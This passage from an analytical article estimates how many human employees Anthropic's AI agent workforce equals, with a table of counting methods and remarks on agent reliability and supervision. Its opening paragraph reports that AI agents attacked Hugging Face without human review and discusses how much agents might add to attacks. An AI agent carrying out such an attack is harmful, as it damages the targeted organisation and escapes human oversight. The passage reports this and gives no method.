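The gap may be smaller for harmful work. An attacker doesn't need to satisfy customers or get a cautious colleague's approval, and can tolerate many failed attempts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked without human review. Evidence that agents add little to ordinary software output is therefore only weak evidence that they would add little to an attack.

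### Converting agents into employees

The estimated size of Anthropic's agent workforce depends heavily on how agents are converted into human workers. The table gives five estimates of the same workforce. The last two are estimates of how many extra people of the same quality as Anthropic's 3,000 technical staff would have been needed to make progress 1.7 times as fast, using two of the published guesses for λ, the parallelization penalty.

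| Way of counting | Equivalent employees |
|---|---|
| Agents running at any one time | 30,000 |
| Hours, if every agent never stopped | 126,000 |
| Hours, at six times those of employees | 32,000 |
| Effect on progress, λ = 0.4 | 8,300 |
| Effect on progress, λ = 0.75 | 3,000 |

On average, each of the 30,000 agents added about as much to progress as a tenth to a quarter of a technical employee. This estimate is very rough, because METR's range for the speed-up is wide and the calculation ignores the computing power that experiments need. The agents may also have been doing very different jobs, so the average may not describe any particular agent well.

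Speed is one reason the answers differ so much. An agent may write in minutes what would take an engineer a day. Idle time has the opposite effect, because some definitions count an agent as running while it waits overnight for a person. A company could double its reported number of agents by leaving finished ones open.

AI agents' reliability varies across tasks far more than a typical employee's does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude matches skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments but has large gaps in judgement. An employer would normally expect someone who can run an experiment to notice when it isn't worth running. With agents, a person often has to make that decision, so adding agents gives their supervisors more work. The number of people available to direct agents may therefore limit how many agents are useful, which would explain why Anthropic's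 technical staff kept growing while its agents multiplied.
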